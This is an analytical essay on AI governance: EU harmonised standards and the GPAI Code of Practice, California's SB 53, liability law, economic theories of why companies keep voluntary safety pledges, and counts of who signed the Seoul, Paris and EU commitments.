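EN 18286, the quality-management standard, is the first to reach the fourth step. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which seems too strong. The standard supports Article 17, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, so like ISO/IEC 42001 it sets requirements for the firm. The requirements for the AI system itself, including data quality, human oversight and robustness, are in Articles 9 to 15. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity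 as covering Articles 9 to 15, so lawyers may dispute how much legal protection a standard on Article 17 can give.

Most of the standards on the system itself are still drafts. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for the Enquiry in May 2026. The table compares EN 18286 with two other drafts, using dates from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

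| Standard | Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (keeping records of what a system does) | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Forecast for 30 May 2027 |

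The logging draft reached the Enquiry more than fifteen months late. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives more encouraging figures for JTC 21, with 18 standards published and 35 under development, but the published ones include a standard on the skills of AI ethicists and technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability.

These delays led the EU to amend the law. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU sector laws. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the purpose was to allow time for harmonised standards and other support. According to the recitals of the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and late preparations by national authorities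 had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The postponement also exempts more systems, because those in service before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard appears on its forecast date and the Commission is equally quick, firms will have about three months to apply it before the December 2027 deadline.

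### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The duties are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The EU relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way for companies to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has the same duties and must show compliance another way.

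Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, go through the Code measure by measure. Its transparency chapter requires signatories to document their models, keep old versions of the documents for ten years and answer requests from firms that build on the models within 14 days. The copyright chapter forbids them to get around technical barriers against copying web pages, and requires a contact point for complaints. The safety and security chapter covers the same ground as the Seoul commitments in more detail. A signatory has to:

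- write a safety framework, with tiers of risk and criteria for accepting a risk;
- identify systemic risks, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- keep a model off the market, or withdraw or restrict it, if the risk is unacceptable, then add safeguards and assess it again;
- give several independent evaluators free access to the model;
- review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if necessary;
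- give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework and of each update within five business days of confirming it.

The Code also provides for a changelog of what the company altered and why. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as at Seoul. But at Seoul companies promised only to share unpublished details with trusted actors "as appropriate", while under the Code a regulator gets the full text by a deadline. The five-day rule requires only notice, so the company can act on a new version without waiting for approval, but it has to expect officials to compare that version with the old one.

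Some of the Code is still vague. For example, its commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk includes a measure requiring a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report deals mainly with the measure that divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It uses the usual legal methods, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, and ends with a checklist for companies. The report doesn't bind a court, but it makes it harder for a company to defend a convenient reading of its own.

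### Holding a company to its own words

California leaves more of the content to the companies. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they manage the risks of models they use only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the penalty at up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

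How easily a breach can be shown therefore depends heavily on the framework's wording. If a company writes that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, then releasing a model without the test is a clear breach. If another company writes that it "may consider" pausing development "as appropriate", it can decide not to pause without breaching its framework, as the similar wording at Seoul also allows. Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most of the twelve frameworks they examined, attached to decisions as important as pausing development.

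Fining a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to write a vaguer one. A $1 million fine is trivial for the largest developers unless a court counts many violations, which weakens both this incentive and the deterrent. The main benefit of SB 53 may be that companies can no longer avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing, and readers can at least see how little a vague framework promises.

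American deception law applies to public promises even where no AI statute does. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. "We test all our models before release" is a claim of fact, so the FTC may have a case if it is false, but the agency would have very little basis for a case over "We intend to prioritise safety research".

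A promise that a company made sincerely and later dropped is harder to classify as deceptive, because the FTC would probably need evidence that the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after dropping it. It is also somewhat unclear whether deception law covers promises made to a government at a summit, since the agency would have to connect them to what customers believed about the product. Unlike SB 53, deception law does not require companies to say anything about safety, so a company that makes no safety claims does not violate it.

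### Contracts and negligence

A buyer can turn a voluntary standard into a duty by writing it into a contract. Suppose a hospital buys software that decides which patients doctors see first, and the contract requires the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the supplier loses the certificate, the hospital can demand a remedy or end the contract. Governments can do this on a large scale because they buy so much, so the NIST framework's use in American procurement matters more than its voluntary status suggests. But the supplier generally owes this duty only to the buyer. If the hospital decides not to enforce the clause, a patient whom the software put at the back of the queue usually cannot enforce it either.

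The patient might sue for negligence instead. They would have to show that the supplier owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (roughly, what a reasonably careful firm would have done) and so caused the harm. Courts often look at industry practice when deciding what was reasonable, so a standard can count against a firm that never adopted it. The patient's lawyer could ask why the supplier skipped a check that ISO or NIST recommends and its competitors carry out.

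Following common practice does not guarantee that a firm will avoid liability either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though tug owners did not generally carry them. By the same reasoning, a certified AI developer could still be held liable if a cheap and obvious test would have revealed the fault.

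Colorado tried to make the legal value of standards more predictable. Its original AI Act let companies use the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for an affirmative defence, an argument that can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true. Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. Such a defence gives firms a strong reason to adopt a standard, but it has the same weakness as a process certificate, because it may protect a firm with good procedures and a harmful product better than it protects the people harmed.

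### Objections to governing by standard

Many critics doubt that standards bodies should settle questions about values. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic", because standards would now implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. Engineers can agree on the dimensions of a plug by measuring it, but they have no comparable way to agree on how much unequal treatment is acceptable in a hiring tool.

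A common defence is that legislators always delegate. Schiff cites research that more than 99% of major American laws from 1947 to 2016 gave meaningful responsibility to agencies. This is a good argument for delegating technical detail, but the comparison is imperfect because an agency is part of the government and CEN is a private association. The Commission reviews a standard before citing it, which restores some public control, but how much depends on whether officials are willing to reject a text that industry has already waited three years for.

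Even a concept that sounds purely technical can be hard to standardise. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) give the example of robustness, which an existing European document defines as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Tamponi and colleagues object that an assessor has to know which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which changes. A filter that picks safe videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a theft detection system as long as it misses few real thefts. A self-driving car has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool its cameras, but such attacks may not matter to a scientist forecasting the spread of a virus.

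One general standard therefore leaves each firm to choose its own tests. Abbott and colleagues rate technical standards as highly precise, but a standard on robustness may not deserve that rating. Tamponi and colleagues propose three layers: general standards for shared terms and principles, specific standards for each field of use, and a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks to which firms can contribute. This would give firms clearer guidance, but it would also require many more standards from a system that is already behind schedule and give industry another way to influence the tests.

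The argument about industry influence is hard to settle because the committee's work is mostly private. The standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on the standards, and they don't publish minutes. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory that the European Commission has failed to ensure a balance of interests. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission said that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that all participants must respect. That hardly answers the complaint, because a code of conduct doesn't tell outsiders who the participants are.

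A better reply from CEN and CENELEC is that people outside industry do take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, to bring more groups into the work. Without an official public list of members, neither side can prove whether these groups have enough experts and time to change a draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in November 2026, though she has no power to compel it.

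Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell copies, so a person may have to pay to read a text that determines whether a product is lawful. Euronews (2024) reported that in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards and overturned the Commission's refusal to release some to two non-profit organisations. The ruling weakened the case for paywalls but did not remove them. More than a year later, Tamponi and colleagues found that copyright still restricted access to standards on AI robustness, and that researchers often relied on other definitions as a result. Large developers can easily afford the documents, so paywalls matter more to academics and campaigners who want to check them.

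To speed up standard-setting, Schiff proposes "living" standards that committees update continually, and rapid-response groups for urgent problems. Frequent updates would help with a technology that changes within months, but a firm that designs a product around a standard needs the text to stay unchanged long enough to finish the work. When CEN and CENELEC speed up approval by letting a draft skip its second vote, they also postpone the changes that people asked for at the Enquiry. Companies with experts on the drafting committee can ask for changes before the Enquiry, but a small charity or university department that first sees the text at that stage may have to wait for the next edition. In the meantime, the Commission can give the first edition legal effect.

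## Why a company would keep a promise no one can enforce

Most pledges AI companies have made since 2023 are not backed by a statute, contract or certificate. A company might still keep one because its managers believe in it, but Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that belief is usually enough. He expects shareholders to replace managers who sacrifice profit for the public good, or competitors to beat them, though the owners of a closely held private firm may be free to accept lower returns. Like Lenox, most of the economists who developed theories of voluntary regulation were writing about pollution, and they looked for ways that keeping a promise could be profitable.

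### Reputation

A company that breaks a promise may lose customers, staff or political goodwill if anyone finds out. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, *L* the loss if the company is caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when *c* is less than *p* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a promise costs a company $10 million and getting caught breaking it costs $30 million. If outsiders have a 20% chance of noticing a breach, the expected loss is $6 million, so the company breaks the promise. If an outside audit raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss is $15 million, so the company keeps it. Keeping the promise becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. The auditor doesn't need the power to fine anyone, because the public imposes the penalty. OECD's *Soft law 2.0* makes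 a similar point, listing independent certification, rankings, labels and monitoring as ways to turn a concern for reputation into a reason to comply.

Vague wording such as "as appropriate" lowers *p*, because it makes a breach harder to prove.

The calculation also assumes that the loss falls on the company that broke its word. Lenox argues that it often doesn't, because outsiders have few reliable measures of how a firm behaves and so judge the whole industry. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical firms fell too. If ten firms split the loss of 30 equally, each loses only 3, and even a firm certain to be caught would not spend 10 to avoid that. Publishing more about itself may not help a careful firm, since Lenox warns that activists might use the information to single it out.

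If companies keep promises to protect their reputations, they should be most reliable on those that outsiders can check and trace to one company, such as publishing a document by a set date. They should be less reliable on promises about internal security, which are harder for outsiders to check, and improve on these when an outside audit begins.

### Clubs that share a good name

A firm can clean up its factories without joining a voluntary programme, so it needs some other reason to join one. The political scientists Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, argue that it joins to share the programme's good reputation. They treat the programme as what economists call a club, whose benefit all members can enjoy at once and outsiders can't have. Their main example is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Setting up the required system and having it audited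 cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per site. In return, the site could advertise a certificate that regulators and some customers respected.

Members would have taken some of their actions anyway, since cutting waste can save money. Potoski and Prakash therefore credit the club only with what members would not have done without it, which is also the test for effect.

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski set two conditions for a club to work. Its rules must demand enough for outsiders to value membership, and it must have credible monitoring and enforcement, for instance through outside audits, published findings and penalties for members who don't comply. Without monitoring and enforcement, a firm can join without following the rules. Once outsiders notice, membership is worth less to the firms that do follow them.

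Strict rules keep some firms out, though. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in every club between attracting members and upholding standards. A club can also become too popular, because its name no longer sets a firm apart once every firm can use it.

ISO 14001 is a doubtful case on these terms. Potoski and Prakash point out that firms with poor records can join, that members don't have to show any improvement in obeying the law, and that ISO seems to have no way to punish members who fall short. Auditors do return every year, and Potoski and Prakash think this may be enough, but that needs to be tested with data.

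Prakash and Potoski think middling firms gain most from joining a club, since the best already have a good reputation and the worst may find the work too expensive. For AI, club theory implies that ISO/IEC 42001 certification should change conduct more than the summit and White House pledges do. None of those pledges states a penalty, so a company that does nothing can still call itself a signatory.

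### Who joins when nobody checks

Lenox thinks voluntary programmes suffer from adverse selection, the problem insurers face when the people who expect to make a claim are the keenest to buy insurance. A firm facing a lawsuit can cite its membership as evidence that it took reasonable care, even if its record is worse than average. This protection is most useful to the firms with the worst records. If nobody screens applicants or checks on members, joining requires almost nothing of a firm, and a programme meant to raise standards fills up with firms that need legal protection.

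Firms that joined in good faith may also make less effort once they have the protection, a problem economists call moral hazard. Screening applicants deals with adverse selection, but only checks on existing members deal with moral hazard.

Marchant expects the opposite kind of selection. Comparing firms that signed a pledge with firms that didn't would overstate the pledge's effect if Marchant is right, and understate it if Lenox is. Either kind of selection may matter less when a government gets most of the leading developers to sign together, as the White House did in 2023.

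Lenox concludes that programmes need explicit penalties. He acknowledges that some sociologists disagree and think shaming, regular contact between firms and new professional norms can change what members want to do. If they are right, members' conduct should improve over the years even without penalties.

An industry can't easily penalize its own members. Antitrust law stops firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and fines would probably worry antitrust authorities too. A member can also escape punishment by leaving, and a trade association that relies on its members is reluctant to drive them out.

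### The threat of a law

Companies may also make promises to avoid government regulation. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created their own age-rating system for this reason.

Suppose a law would cost a firm $40 million and has a 50% chance of passing if the firm does nothing. The expected cost is $20 million, so the firm should be willing to spend up to that much on voluntary measures that would make the government drop the law. If the chance of passing falls to 10%, the limit falls to $4 million. The government may agree because the law might never pass, and because a firm that chooses its own methods can often achieve the same result more cheaply.

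Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model this bargain formally. They find that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and that the firm generally makes more effort when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the firm may even do as much as would be best for society.

When several firms are involved, each would rather let the others do the work, which can prevent an agreement but doesn't always. Suppose the law would cost each of ten firms 40, and the government will drop it if at least four of them spend 15 each on voluntary measures. If exactly four take part, each prefers to pay 15, because quitting would bring on the law and cost it 40. The other six pay nothing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) reaches a similar result for an industry that faces an emissions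 tax unless it meets a joint target. Some of the firms have reason to join even though the others free-ride.

In a model by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, the public has to spend time and money to campaign for a law, so firms only need to do enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble. That may be much less than the law would have required.

In all of these models, the firm makes an effort to remove a threat. If the threat goes away for another reason, such as an election, the firm has no reason to continue. Its effort should therefore fall when a law becomes less likely, even if the text of the pledge stays the same. An AI company that sells worldwide faces several legislatures at once, so a federal retreat from regulation in the US might matter less if the EU or California is still pursuing it.

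Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offers a less flattering explanation for agreements in which a government gives firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. On this view, a new pledge can be a sign that no law is coming, and nobody should expect much effort from the companies that sign it. Which explanation fits a particular pledge depends on how close a law was when the companies signed.

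### Policies for display

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from their daily work, a practice they called decoupling. An AI company might satisfy investors and officials by publishing a detailed safety policy and appointing a committee to oversee it, while its product teams release models on a schedule the committee can't change. This can happen without anyone lying, and the people who wrote the policy may believe in it.

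The argument assumes that outsiders reward a company for having the policy, that following the policy would get in the way of the work, and that outsiders rarely look at the work. Some of the firms Lenox calls "laggards", which join a programme for legitimacy and don't meet its standards, fit this description. But decoupling can also happen at a company that fully intended to comply when it signed.

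Decoupling and the reputation calculation both imply that companies will keep the promises outsiders can see. An audit should push a company that was weighing the odds of getting caught to do what it promised, but a company that has decoupled its policy from its practice may just produce better paperwork. This is especially likely if the auditor reads records and doesn't test the system, as can happen with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

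Even if a company publishes a policy only for show, other people can later use it against the company. Employees can quote it to a manager who wants to skip a test, and under California's SB 53 the state can penalise a large developer for not following its own framework.

### The race between companies

Keeping a promise may put a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals have made no such promise or have broken theirs. Lenox writes that in an ordinary market, if customers don't reward restraint, competitors with lower costs push the price down until the careful firm has to leave. For an AI developer, the main disadvantage may be lost time. If a company holds back a model for more safety work, its rivals can use the delay to win customers.

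The table gives invented profits for one company, which has promised to finish a safety test before releasing a model. Its rival has made the same promise, and each company can keep it or break it.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | 10 |
| Company releases early | 70 | 30 |

In this standard prisoner's dilemma, releasing early earns the company 20 more whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release early and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited.

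The company still risks its reputation if it breaks the promise, but keeping the promise now costs 20 rather than 10. Since it would lose 30 if caught, the chance of detection would have to be above two in three for the company to keep its word. The audit in the earlier example, with a one in two chance of detection, would no longer be enough.

Companies that compete for years can also cooperate as long as the others do and punish anyone who cheats. Lenox cites lobster-fishing communities in New England that cut the buoys off the traps of people who overfished. AI companies can't legally sabotage each other, and antitrust law limits what they can do together. They could retaliate by releasing their own models early, but that would endanger the people the promise was supposed to protect.

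A binding rule solves the problem more directly, because each company knows its rivals must wait too. So a company could sincerely support a law requiring it to do what it won't do alone. The dilemma is also weaker if customers care about safety. If hospitals and banks refused to buy untested models, a company that waited would lose much less than the table shows.

If the race matters as much as this argument implies, companies will keep promises that barely slow them down, such as publishing reports, but will break or rewrite more demanding ones, such as delaying or withholding a model, when a rival is close behind.

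### Soft law as a stage on the way to binding rules

Many defenders of voluntary rules agree that the rules are weak, but see them as temporary. Marchant argues that organisations can revise soft law quickly and try several approaches at once. He cites a 2018 report by Britain's House of Lords that recommended a voluntary AI code, which could later become the basis for a statute. Legislating instead, while the technology is still poorly understood, might lock in the wrong rules.

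The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts this argument for the early years of a technology. He has supported soft law and served on the expert group whose principles fed into the EU's AI Act. But in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. He compares a run of substitutive declarations to a central bank printing money. Each new one is worth less because governments and companies have learned that nothing happens afterwards. Signing is easy and refusing looks bad, so everyone signs and carries on much as before. The public may then believe that somebody is in charge, which reduces the pressure for a law.

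Floridi offers four signs that a text is iterative:

- it has an expiry date or a review mechanism;
- its drafters present it as preparation for a binding rule, with a timeline;
- it gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors;
- it requires some monitoring or reporting.

He considers a text with none of these almost certainly substitutive, though even a text with all four may have no effect if politicians lose interest. By this test, he classes the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the later Paris and New Delhi declarations as substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles, because the OECD already had a peer review system and the principles played a part in the drafting of the AI Act.

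The test is useful for declarations, but its implications for the promises companies made at Seoul are less clear. Those promises named the companies responsible, set a date for publishing safety frameworks and required some public reporting. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 have since taken up the idea of a safety framework. Lawmakers might have done this without Seoul, and Floridi's main claim is about international rules, which don't include the code or SB 53. Still, these developments look more like progress towards binding rules than like repetition.

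Floridi presents the EU's data protection law and the AI Act as successes of iterative soft law, since both drew on earlier non-binding principles, but also as the remedy for 15 years of failed self-regulation by technology companies. Both descriptions can be true, because public bodies wrote many of the principles and companies wrote the failed codes. But someone watching in 2015 would have seen both kinds of text accumulating and might have struggled to say which would lead to a law.

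His evidence that repeated declarations lose their force is also indirect. It comes from research on how people respond to repeated warnings, such as tornado alerts, and from the record of technology companies. None of it measures how governments or AI developers responded to each new declaration. He says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely.

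The case for trying rules out first depends on somebody recording the results. When ten companies test their models in ten different ways, a legislature can copy the method that worked best, but only if the companies publish what they found and don't just say that they take testing seriously.

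## Who has signed, adopted or been certified

Marchant expects careful firms to join voluntary programmes, Lenox expects the joiners to be firms that want to hide a poor record, and Floridi thinks nearly everyone will sign a text that imposes no burden. Counts of signatories can test some of these predictions, provided each count includes a date and the number of parties that could have signed.

### 634 programmes by 2019

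Researchers at Arizona State University, including Marchant, collected 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. About 90% of them date from 2017 to 2019, according to Brookings. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who worked on the database with Marchant, said on a Carnegie Council podcast that perhaps 20 appeared in the first fifteen years or so.

About 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mention some mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That count is generous because it includes programmes that mention only an internal committee or a set of indicators, and mentioning a committee doesn't prove that it met. Marchant said on the podcast that the mechanisms were not equally effective.

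The team found programmes in about 65 jurisdictions, mostly in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. They searched mainly in English and used machine translation for some other languages, so they probably overstate the lead of English-speaking countries. The database also can't measure uptake, because it counts every code equally, however many firms have adopted it.

### Governments at the summits

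Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian government's copy. The Seoul text came from a smaller meeting of leaders, so the lower number doesn't mean that eighteen governments refused. China, for example, is not among the ten, but the UK government says China took part in person in the next day's discussions.

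The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, although both had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Sixty-one states did sign, among them China, France, Germany and India, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, a Lithuanian news report. That is just under a third of the 193 members of the United Nations, and more than twice the Bletchley total. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, criticised excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The British government said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

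The Paris Declaration of November 2026, also known as the Paris Call, has far fewer government signatures. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026) lists the governments at the meeting as those six plus Japan, Britain, Sierra Leone and the United States, which sent its treasury secretary. So six of the ten signed, or seven if Global News is right to include Japan among the first endorsers. China did not sign either.

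Ten companies also signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. The text remains open for signature, so all of these numbers could rise.

### Company frameworks after Seoul

The UK government announced the Seoul pledge with 16 companies on 21 May 2024. Four more joined on 7 February 2025: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). All 20 had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which began on 10 February.

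Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and tracks companies' safety policies.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list, covers the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

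The deadline seems to have mattered. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, say that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025 to twelve, so at most five had one at the start of the year. By March, when METR's list named only Nvidia besides the eight companies above, eleven companies had one. At least six therefore published theirs within about three months, around the promised date, and only Nvidia followed in the rest of the year. This fits the prediction that reputation works best on promises that outsiders can check and trace to one company, though reputation evidently didn't work on Mistral or Zhipu.

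Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since helped write a framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives developers in general guidance on releasing models that anyone can download, so outsiders can't tell from it what Zhipu will do with its own models.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the 20 Seoul signatories, but they have signed a domestic pledge. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that 17 Chinese companies, including these two, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Five others signed an updated version in July 2025. Almost none of these 22 companies signed the Seoul commitments.

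Counts of company frameworks will be harder to interpret from 2026 onwards. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so a large developer may publish a new framework only because the law requires it.

### Signatories of the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had 26 signatories when the European Commission released the first names on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 by February 2026. An earlier version of the Commission's list also had 29, counting 28 full signatories and xAI, which signed one of the three chapters.

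In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories plus xAI. Eight earlier signatories, including Lawise, Accexible and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and the only new one was AI Studio Delta. The Commission gives no reason for the changes on the page. Perhaps some of the eight didn't provide general-purpose models, in which case the Code never applied to them and the earlier totals were inflated. The number of full signatories fell by a quarter, but none of the eight is a leading developer, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all stayed, so the Code covers about as much of frontier AI development as it did before.

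Meta's refusal was the most prominent. It came on 18 July 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Meta argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was going the wrong way on AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). No major Chinese developer is listed as a signatory.

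The European Commission (2025) told companies that for signatories it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code, which would make supervision more predictable and reduce paperwork. According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission announced stricter controls for companies that do not sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

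### Reports, certificates and the NIST framework

Filing a report with the OECD is the closest equivalent to adopting the G7's Hiroshima code. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 participating organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods. The code has no fixed list of intended parties, so a participation rate can't be calculated.

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can be a misleading measure of adoption. Each certificate covers only the scope written on it, which may be one product line or one office, and one company can hold several. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply, so even thousands of certificates could represent a tiny share of eligible organisations. Figures from firms that sell audits also deserve suspicion, because these firms benefit if the standard looks popular.

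Firms don't register with NIST to use its framework, so anyone counting users has to ask them and take their answers on trust.

### Do companies avoid demanding texts?

Uptake may fall as a text becomes more precise and more binding, but the declarations support this only in part. Sixty-one states signed a statement in favour of open, ethical and trustworthy AI, while six signed the Paris Call, in which the governments promised, among other things, confidential channels for whistleblowers. However, the United States and Britain refused to sign the February 2025 text, even though it was vague too. The change of American government since Bletchley probably explains the American refusal better than the wording does.

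Comparing the same companies across several instruments is fairer. The table shows how many of the 20 Seoul companies took each later step, counting SpaceX's signature on the White House accord as xAI's.

| Step | Date of count | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | December 2025 | 12 |
| Signed the EU Code in full | September 2026 | 8 |
| Signed the White House accord | September 2026 | 6 |
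| Signed the Paris Call | November 2026 | 5 |

More of the companies signed the EU Code than signed either the accord or the Paris Call, even though the Code is the most detailed of the four texts and the only one backed by a regulator. This suggests that companies don't simply avoid demanding texts. The comparison is rough, since the accord's signatories are all American, the Paris Call was a day old when Stanciuc counted, and a firm that doesn't offer its models in Europe has no reason to sign the Code. The Code also offers companies something in return, which neither the accord nor the Paris Call does as directly.

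Whether a company signs also seems to depend on who is asking. Google and Meta signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 but did not sign President Macron's declaration six weeks later, which the US government hadn't signed either. The accord is hardly the less demanding text, since it includes a commitment to outside audits.

The avoidance theory does better inside the safety frameworks, where companies choose what to write. METR checked the twelve for nine common elements.

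| Element of the framework | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

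All twelve companies say they may update their frameworks, which costs them nothing. Four don't give any condition under which they would stop developing a model, although the Seoul pledge raises that possibility. Eleven do cover protecting model weights, even though it is expensive, but they have a commercial reason to protect their weights and little commercial reason to halt development.

### Do companies sign what they already do?

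Meta's choices are good evidence that companies sign commitments that match what they already do. After refusing the General-Purpose AI Code, Meta joined a different voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, describes the move as a continuation of labelling work that Meta began in February 2024. xAI's choice looks similar. It had already published a safety framework when it signed the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code, and it turned down the other two chapters.

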